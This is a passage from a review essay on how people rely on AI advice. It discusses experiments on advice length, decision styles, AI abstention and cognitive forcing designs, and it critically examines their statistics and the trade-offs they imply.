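Unlike these experiments, *Effects of Information Length and Implementation Intentions on Adherence to Weight Management* (Ahmadyar, Szypula and colleagues, 2025) compared short text with long text, though the advice did not come from an AI. The researchers recruited 200 patients from a digital weight-management service in Britain and gave each of them one strategy, such as eating vegetables before the rest of a meal. Some patients read 70 to 100 words about what to do, while the others read 600 to 700 words, with more about why the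 strategy works. An app then asked them every day for two weeks whether they had used the strategy.

The main analysis covered the 169 people who answered on at least seven days. Those with the short text used their strategy on 74% of days and those with the long text on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .13). Need for cognition did not clearly change the effect of length (P = .25). The researchers had made no firm prediction about either result. They had predicted that people with a higher need for cognition would prefer longer text, but they found no sign of any association (P = .92).

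An exploratory analysis seemed to favour short text. The researchers had asked people whether they like to understand the reasoning behind a doctor's advice or are happy to take it without that. When the researchers included these answers in the analysis, the effect of length became statistically significant (P = .03).

| | People | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to take a doctor's advice | 37 | 83% | 66% |
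| Like to understand the reasoning | 132 | 72% | 69% |

The 37 people in the first row probably produced this result. This kind of analysis usually gives both rows equal weight, however many people are in them, so it estimates the effect of length as 10 points, the average of 17 and 3. The difference across all participants was only about 5 points. The two rows did not differ significantly (P = .11), and the effect of length was no longer significant (P = .47) when the researchers included all 200 people and counted missing days as days without the strategy.

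The question about doctors may not measure need for cognition, since it correlated only weakly with the standard questionnaire (r = 0.19). Someone who happily takes a doctor's advice may just trust doctors.

People given the longer text did take in some of it. Their odds of correctly identifying the reason behind their strategy were about three times those of people given the short text, but people given the short text found it easier to remember what they had read. Ahmadyar and colleagues suggest that this easier recall could be how short text helps people follow advice. It would not help them judge whether the advice is right, and all the advice in this experiment was sound.

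### People who pass decisions on

People also differ in how they handle the stress of making a decision. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire that measures several coping styles. Vigilant people gather information thoroughly before deciding. Hypervigilant people decide hurriedly and anxiously. Buck-passers leave decisions to others, and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

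In the experiment, 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could answer alone or open ChatGPT's verdict, and then open an explanation of up to three sentences. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. On average, people opened 30% of the verdicts and 23% of the explanations.

People with high buck-passing scores consulted the AI more but read less. They opened 33% of the verdicts, compared with 25% for people with low scores, and said they relied on the AI more. After opening an explanation, people answered 0.4 seconds sooner for each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale, and about 0.5 seconds later for each extra point on vigilance. Hypervigilance predicted neither how often people opened the verdict nor how long they read.

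Satisficing can explain this pattern. Buck-passers tend to have less confidence in their own decisions, so they would find the AI's answer good enough sooner, as Beth did. Vigilant people would want to be surer before they stop. But buck-passers may also be saving effort, if they find decisions more stressful than others do and so gain more by handing them over.

These differences are small. Average reading time was 14 seconds, and it differed by about 2.4 seconds between someone with a fairly low buck-passing score and someone with a fairly high one. The link between buck-passing and opening verdicts weakened (p = .06) when Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Buck-passers were not significantly less accurate. The explanations were so short that the experiment can't show whether vigilant people would finish a long one.

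The three decision styles together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether people opened a verdict. Differences among the people and among the statements explained about 47%, but the published figures do not separate the two. Some people may well consult an AI consistently while others consistently don't, but their decision styles barely predict who does which.

Mei and colleagues describe the styles as ways of coping with stress that depend on the context, not as fixed traits. The same person might research a mortgage for weeks but let a friend choose the restaurant. They also mention a 2018 study that compared people who usually look for the best option with people who usually settle for a good enough one. The two groups did not differ in how they used a system's recommendations.

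How people rated their own knowledge of nutrition mattered more than their decision-making style. Those who rated their knowledge as average had about 1.8 times the odds of opening a verdict, compared with those who rated it above average. The odds were only about 1.3 times as high for people with a fairly high buck-passing score as for those with a fairly low one.

### The burden of judging advice

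People's belief in their own expertise can also change how they respond to receiving less advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that sometimes withholds its advice in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and chose again. They never learned whether they had been right.

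For one group, the AI advised on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two questions it displayed only "No advice available." They had picked those two questions at random, so the advice this group did receive was no better than the first group's. On the last two questions, the AI recommended to each participant in both groups a good option that they had not chosen, and the researchers counted how many people switched to it.

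They classed the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest as experts, whatever their qualifications.

| | People | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 115 | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Everyone else | 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

The second row covers about three times as many people, and the change there was about a third as large and in the opposite direction. Weighted by the number of people, the two changes average −0.1 points, so an experiment that ignored expertise would have found almost no effect from withholding advice. The fall among non-experts could be chance, but the difference between the two groups probably isn't (p = .016).

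Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of judging advice. A person who is confident in her answer has to compare it with every recommendation and decide whether to change it, so withholding some advice saves her effort. A person who finds finance difficult gains nothing, because she still has to answer the question, now without help. Asked afterwards how mentally demanding the experience had been, experts rated it 2.6 out of 5 if the AI had always advised them and 2.1 if it had sometimes withheld advice. Everyone else rated it 2.8 in both cases.

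The experts' behaviour over time fits this explanation. The next table shows how often experts accepted the AI's advice on questions they had first answered wrong. "Early" means before the first question that the researchers treated differently in the two groups.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI always advised | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| AI sometimes withheld advice | 60.6% | 67.2% |

Withholding advice seems to have kept experts from losing interest in it more than it persuaded them to follow it. The advice was always sound, so experts who lost interest were not reacting to mistakes. On the effort-reward account, they may have grown tired of weighing each recommendation and settled on keeping their own answers. But these figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline among experts who always received advice could be due to chance (p = .082).

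The evidence that burden caused the difference is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. In their analysis, lower burden accounts for about 2.3 of the 15.1 points. They report that withholding advice had almost no remaining effect after they allowed for burden, but they estimated that effect for experts and non-experts together, so a rise in one group would have cancelled out a fall in the other. They also measured burden after the decisions, and people who had decided to ignore the AI may have remembered its advice as more tiresome.

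Experts might also have disliked being contradicted. On two of the earlier questions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one, so an expert could have concluded that it would disagree with whatever she said. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later. But only about half of the 115 experts had the AI that always advised, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

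The effect of withholding advice depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on their actual skill as measured by their first answers. Qualified experts can also be reluctant to change their minds. When the dermatologists' first rating was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases. More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less. This does not seem to be because they could tell when it was wrong, since the dermatologists as a group abandoned 14% of their right answers after seeing wrong advice.

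If judging advice is a burden, longer advice should be more of one, and experts should start to ignore it sooner. This is still a guess, because Wolczynski and colleagues varied how often people received advice, not how much they had to read each time.

### The same person on another question

Perceived expertise depends partly on the question, since a self-rated expert in finance may know nothing about skin lesions. A person's first answer depends on the question even more. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with their first answer. The same person would therefore read some explanations and skip others in a single session.

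Confidence can vary from question to question in the same way. In the research that Mei and colleagues review, people's self-confidence guided whether they accepted an AI's suggestions. The dermatologists' results are less clear. Their trust in the AI predicted their reliance on it about equally well whether or not they were confident in their first rating, but confidence may still have affected reliance. The researchers inferred confidence from how close a rating was to either end of the scale.

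The AI's confidence also matters. In the loan experiment, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. People with a high need for cognition saw the same mix of confidence levels as people with a low need, so an average over all eight loans would hide the difference between high and low confidence.

Experience with AI is between a trait and a situation, because people carry it from one question to the next but it grows with use. In the dropout experiment, text explanations had a much smaller effect on people who had used AI before. Among the volunteers who judged statements about food, those who thought chatbots were usually right had about 1.3 times the odds of opening a verdict compared with the others. Either group might behave differently after a month of good or bad answers.

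To find out how much the effect of length depends on the person, researchers could give the same people many questions with short and long advice. They could then check whether each person's reaction to length on half of the questions predicts their reaction on the other half. If it doesn't, no personality questionnaire will predict it either.

### How many people a trait needs

Experiments large enough to detect an average effect are usually too small to show that the effect differs between two kinds of people. If researchers split their participants into equal halves and compare the effects in each, the estimated difference has a standard error twice that of the average effect. They therefore need four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the average effect.

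The weight-management experiment by Ahmadyar and colleagues, for example, had 169 participants. It would have needed about 540 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of length as small as the one observed, and about 2,200 to have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between people with a high and a low need for cognition.

Dividing participants into small subgroups also gives researchers many chances to find an effect that isn't real. If they run independent tests of five traits that have no effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The chance is higher if they can choose where to divide high scorers from low scorers after seeing the results.

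## Whether shorter, partial or delayed advice makes people think more

A designer who wants people to think about AI advice can leave part of it out, add a warning, or make people wait for it. These changes also test the four competing accounts of why people fail to check advice. For example, removing the answer and leaving the explanation should make people read more if they had been accepting the answer because it was the first good-enough one they saw, but it should make little difference if they already read the explanation and find it convincing.

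Researchers call many of these changes cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before making a diagnosis, or have to consider an alternative first.

Most of the experiments measure whether people follow wrong advice less often. That doesn't show whether they think more, because a person who ignores the AI altogether never follows wrong advice either.

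### Giving the reasons without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning as a measure of how carefully people thought. They expected participants to remember an explanation only after processing it with some care. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. One tested whether the person already knew the fact, one came with help, and one tested whether the person had learned it.

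The researchers scored learning as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50% right to 75% right would score 0.5. In separate experiments, the researchers compared three designs of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people got after answering without AI. One told people only whether they were right, and the other also gave an explanation.

| AI help | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from feedback with the explanation |
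|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation together | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs helped people choose better while the help was on the screen. But when the AI gave its answer, people learned no more than from being told whether they were right. When it gave only the explanation, they learned about as much as from feedback that included the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with at least 270 new people and found the same pattern.

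This is hard to explain with the persuasion account. If people in the first experiment had followed the advice because they read the reason and found it convincing, they should have learned the reason. Satisficing and the effort-reward account both explain why they didn't. People who can see the answer have little need to read the sentence below it, but when the answer is missing, reading that sentence is the quickest way to find it.

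Gajos and Mamykina had expected people who answered first to learn, because they would want to know why the AI disagreed with them. These participants changed many answers to match the AI's, and their final answers were right more often than their first ones, but they seem to have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without working through its reason. Another possibility is that people pay more attention to an explanation given as feedback on their answer than to one given as optional advice from a machine.

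The comparison between designs is indirect because participants weren't randomly assigned to the different experiments. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the answer in the others, so the arrows may account for some of the learning. The AI was always right, so these experiments can't show whether people who see only an explanation are better at rejecting wrong advice.

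*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) later tested this and found the opposite, at least for some people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the questions, and on those its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, if the person wanted to become more flexible, it might support running by saying that running is intense. Among participants with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw the AI's answers (p = .04), but they also followed the wrong advice more often (p = .04).

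Both results only just reach statistical significance, and a comparison of all six groups in that experiment found no clear difference in learning. If the results are real, they support the persuasion account, because these people engaged with the explanation enough to learn from it and were also misled more often. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly objects that cognitive forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. People who think harder about a one-sided explanation may just get better at seeing the reasons in its favor.

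### Leaving out part of the explanation

Designers can also keep the answer and shorten the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, the AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

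People who saw partial explanations followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw none, but more often than people who saw full ones. This result fits the effort-reward account more easily than the idea that a full explanation makes people feel they can stop thinking. If that idea were right, partial explanations should have done better than full ones, because they left people something to work out. To see how the effort-reward account explains the result, suppose an AI claims that a route of length 14 is the shortest of seven. Someone who sees the lengths of all six other routes can check the claim at a glance, but someone who sees only three of them has to work out the rest, and may not bother.

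Shorter advice can be worse when it leaves out material that makes an answer quicker to check. Highlighted routes made answers quicker to check in the mazes that Vasconcelos et al. used, but a long written argument may not.

### A warning, highlights or a missing last step

Bo and colleagues tested both additions and removals in their experiment with logic puzzles and jars. Each of the 400 participants answered two puzzles and estimated the contents of two jars, first alone and then with advice. They could earn up to 26 cents on top of their pay of $1.28 for right answers, or for estimates within 10% of the true number. The control group saw the AI's answer and its explanation. The other three groups saw one of these versions:

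- the same advice with a sentence at the end that reminded them to verify it, since the chatbot might not know their full situation
- the same advice with highlights on the words the model had been unsure of
- the explanation without the answer

The highlights were red for words the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink for words below about 61%. In the version without the answer, the jar advice stopped before the last calculation, so anyone who wanted the AI's number of chickpeas had to divide 282.6 by 0.52.

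The disclaimer adds a sentence but no reasons for or against the answer, so the persuasion account predicts little effect. If people judge advice by its length, the extra sentence should if anything make them trust it more. On the other two accounts, the disclaimer could make people check the answer by lowering their trust in the AI. A satisficing person would no longer find the answer good enough, and someone who weighs effort against reward would expect to gain more from checking. Removing the answer should make people read the explanation if the missing step is easy, and ignore the advice if that step is hard.

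The table shows how often people followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following the advice. The ratio is how often people followed helpful advice divided by how often they followed unhelpful advice.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlights | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
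| Puzzles, wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Puzzles, ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, helpful advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars, unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars, ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the puzzles (p = .04). On the puzzles, the highlights and removing the answer made people reject significantly more wrong advice, but these people also seemed to reject more right advice. On the jars, removing the answer significantly reduced how often people moved towards the AI's number, whether or not moving would have helped them.

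The disclaimer's apparent success could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of the three versions with the control group's four times, once for the puzzles and once for each of three definitions of reliance on the jars. If no version had any effect and these 12 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. They were not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Each group also gave only about 200 answers to the puzzles.

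Better reliance on the advice did not clearly produce better answers. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the puzzles right alone and 46.1% with advice. No version differed significantly from the control. If people had always given the correct answer when either they or the AI had it, they would have got 62.1% right.

People can spend longer on advice without relying on it more appropriately. People with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as the control group did. People who had to work out the AI's answer took much longer, and on the jars their relative time was nearly double. Yet the disclaimer had the best ratio on the puzzles, and leaving out the answer brought no clear improvement on either task. People probably spent much of the extra time working out what the AI's answer was, which they had to do before they could judge it.

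It is also unclear how the disclaimer worked. If it had made people read more carefully, they should have taken longer, but they did not. They may have used the same time better, or the improvement may be due to chance.

In the jar experiment, removing the answer led many people to ignore the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that people were satisfied with their own estimate (satisficing) or thought the calculation wasn't worth the effort (effort-reward). In the nutrition experiment, by contrast, the missing step was easy. Someone who has just read that avocados contain a lot of fat can quickly pick the meal with the avocado. This may be why leaving out the answer led people to learn in the nutrition experiment but to ignore the advice in the jar experiment, though the two also differ in many other ways.

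### Waiting, asking and answering first

In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographed meals. The AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. Some people who saw its advice immediately also got a note when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either clicked a button to see the advice, answered first and could then revise, or waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

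None of these designs changes the text, so the length-cue account predicts no effect. The persuasion account also predicts no effect, unless people use the time to think of objections. Satisficing predicts that people with time to form their own answer will more often find it good enough and ignore the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. The effort-reward account predicts something similar for people who answer first, because they have already done the work that copying the AI's answer would have saved them.

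The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The figures for the meals the AI got right are calculated from the other two rows.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. People found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though still much less often than people who had no AI. But overall accuracy hardly changed. The designs gained about 19 percentage points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 on the other three-quarters, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. (The loss is approximate, because it comes from rounded averages.)

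The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Each had only part of the data, so it is unclear whether the wait, the button or the first answer contributed most to the effect.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to follow automated advice.

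In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice with a real AI model that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. When they had the choice, they asked only 26.5% of the time and were about as accurate as when they always saw the answer. They followed the answer more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

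In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score that showed how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 12.6% of the pairs. After asking for the score, people were less likely to follow the AI and more likely to be wrong, mainly because they rejected correct advice. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict. If so, asking for the score was a sign of doubt, but it didn't help people decide whether their doubt was justified.

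In a third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone and some with the verdict on the screen. For the rest, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The table shows how many errors people made per 1,000 pairs with each kind of advice.

| | Advice at once | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 21 | 28 |
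| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice makes people rely less on it, whether it is right or wrong, so they avoid some of its errors but lose some of its benefits. This conclusion describes how people treated the advice they saw. But people who first answered on their own agreed with the AI more often in their final answers, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

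Of the 28 errors in the bottom half of the second column, 19 came from people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own. The design gave them no information, so they had no prompt to reconsider. The other 9 came from people who were right at first and changed their minds. The AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so these figures rest on few cases. The difference in overall accuracy between the two designs could also be chance.

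In the face task, people who had committed to an answer were good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice 16% of the time, a ratio of about 3.7. The ratio was 1.17 for the puzzles in Bo and colleagues' control group, where people also answered first. The ratios probably differ because people can look at two faces again and judge for themselves. First answers were right about 88% of the time for the faces, compared with 36% for the puzzles. A second look may not help much if people lack the knowledge to use it.

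### When rejecting more advice pays

Most of these designs make people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when a person disagrees with it.

In Bo and colleagues' puzzle results, people followed right advice 58% of the time without the AI's answer on the screen, compared with 66% with it. They followed wrong advice 37% of the time instead of 56%. That is a loss of 8 percentage points when the advice is right and a gain of 19 when it is wrong. Suppose a person and the AI disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is always right. The table shows how many right answers the person ends up with.

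| AI right in | Answer shown | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 55.0 | 60.5 |
| 70 of 100 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| 90 of 100 | 63.8 | 58.5 |

The two designs are equal at the point where the gains match the losses:

break-even share = gain on wrong advice ÷ (gain on wrong advice + loss on right advice) = 19 ÷ (19 + 8) ≈ 70%

If the AI is right in fewer than 70% of its disagreements with the user, leaving out its answer helps the user. If it is right more often, the user would do better seeing the answer. People who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If that result holds up, the disclaimer would help at any level of accuracy.

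The AI's share of right answers in disagreements is usually lower than its overall accuracy, because many of the questions it gets right are ones the person also gets right. In the face-matching experiment, the AI was right about 92.5% of all pairs but only about 64% of those where people first disagreed with it. If a question has two options and the two make their errors independently, the share is:

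AI's accuracy × person's error rate ÷ (AI's accuracy × person's error rate + AI's error rate × person's accuracy)

For someone who is right 60% of the time alone, the AI has to be right about 78% of the time overall to reach the break-even share of 70%. For someone who is right 80% of the time alone, it has to be right about 90% of the time. The same design could therefore help a skilled person and harm a novice who uses the same AI.

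The example favors cognitive forcing by assuming that the person is right whenever the AI is wrong. On a question with five options, both can be wrong, and then she is still wrong after rejecting the AI's advice. The example also assumes that people would follow the advice at the same rates however accurate the AI is, but in practice they might learn to trust a more accurate AI more.

Some errors also do more harm than others. If following wrong advice were three times as harmful as missing right advice, the gain would count as 57 points instead of 19, and the break-even share would rise to about 88%. Kokje and colleagues suggest that scepticism is more valuable in high-risk settings such as passport control and healthcare. But high stakes alone don't justify more scepticism, because rejecting right advice can be as dangerous as following wrong advice, for example when a doctor dismisses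 a correct warning about a tumour.

### Letting software choose the kind of help

A system could avoid the trade-off if it gave full advice only when the AI was right. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried to build such a system for the exercise questions. For each question, their software could give no help, an explanation only, an answer with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The situation included the person's need for cognition, how well she had done so far, the kind of knowledge the question tested, and whether the AI was right. One version of the software learned to maximize right answers on the current question, and another to maximize what people could later answer without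 help.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for right answers led to more right answers than always showing the AI's answer and explanation. This was true both for people with a high need for cognition and for those with a low one. In the larger experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with its help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

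However, the researchers had told the software when the AI was wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real system might estimate how likely an error is, but it would sometimes withhold right advice and show wrong advice. Each question also had only two options, so software that knew the AI was wrong could have recommended the other option and been right every time. This makes beating the AI's 73% a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

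The software succeeded mostly by withholding the AI's help on questions the AI got wrong, or by hiding it behind a button that people with a low need for cognition seldom clicked, not by making people think. This supports a simple way to reduce overreliance, since people can't follow wrong advice they never see, but it is little evidence of whether they would check the advice if they did see it.

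The version trained for learning was less successful. People with a low need for cognition learned more from it than from the version trained for right answers in the smaller experiment, but not in the larger one. In both experiments, it was not clearly better than always showing the answer and explanation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues think the software had little to choose from because few kinds of help are known to make people learn.

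In their smaller experiment, how much people learned had almost no correlation with how often they followed wrong advice (r = 0.008, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.12). Many studies of cognitive forcing treat a fall in overreliance as a sign that people are thinking harder. That inference is unsafe if overreliance and learning can vary independently, and researchers would then need to measure both.

### Designs people dislike and warnings they stop noticing

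People may reject a design that helps them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites the meal experiment as evidence that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The experiment's ratings were milder than that description. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance, and they found the task no more difficult.

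The stronger evidence is that people who trusted the AI more, or liked their design more, tended to find the right ingredient less often when the AI was wrong. This correlation could mean that the designs that protect people from the AI's mistakes are unpleasant to use. It could also mean that people who are inclined to trust AI give it good ratings and follow its wrong advice, whichever design they use.

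Dislike was clearer in Bo and colleagues' study, where all three groups given altered advice rated it as less helpful than the control group rated theirs. The group given highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and said it gave them less confidence, but highlights had not significantly improved the ratio on either task. The disclaimer is a better example of people disliking something that seemed to help, because they rated that advice as less helpful even though they seemed to use it better on the puzzles.

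Thinking harder doesn't have to be unpleasant. In the smaller exercise experiment, people with a low need for cognition who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more. But people in all of these experiments had to use the design they were given. Outside an experiment, someone annoyed by a 30-second wait can switch to another chatbot, and then the wait won't help them.

Even people who keep using a design may stop noticing it. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unnecessary, and *Who Does What?* mentions a similar problem among physicians. Participants who were shown the disclaimer saw it only four times each. Bo and colleagues suspect that it would work best for new or occasional chatbot users.

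Satisficing gives a reason to expect the effect to fade. If a warning works by lowering trust in the AI, a run of good answers should raise trust again until people accept answers without reading them. It would be reasonable to ignore a warning that comes with every answer, because it doesn't help people choose which answers to check. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as without the warnings. If the chatbot instead puts warnings on 20 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong and an answer without one has a 2.5% chance.

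Bo and colleagues likewise suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. This requires a system that can roughly estimate its chance of being wrong.
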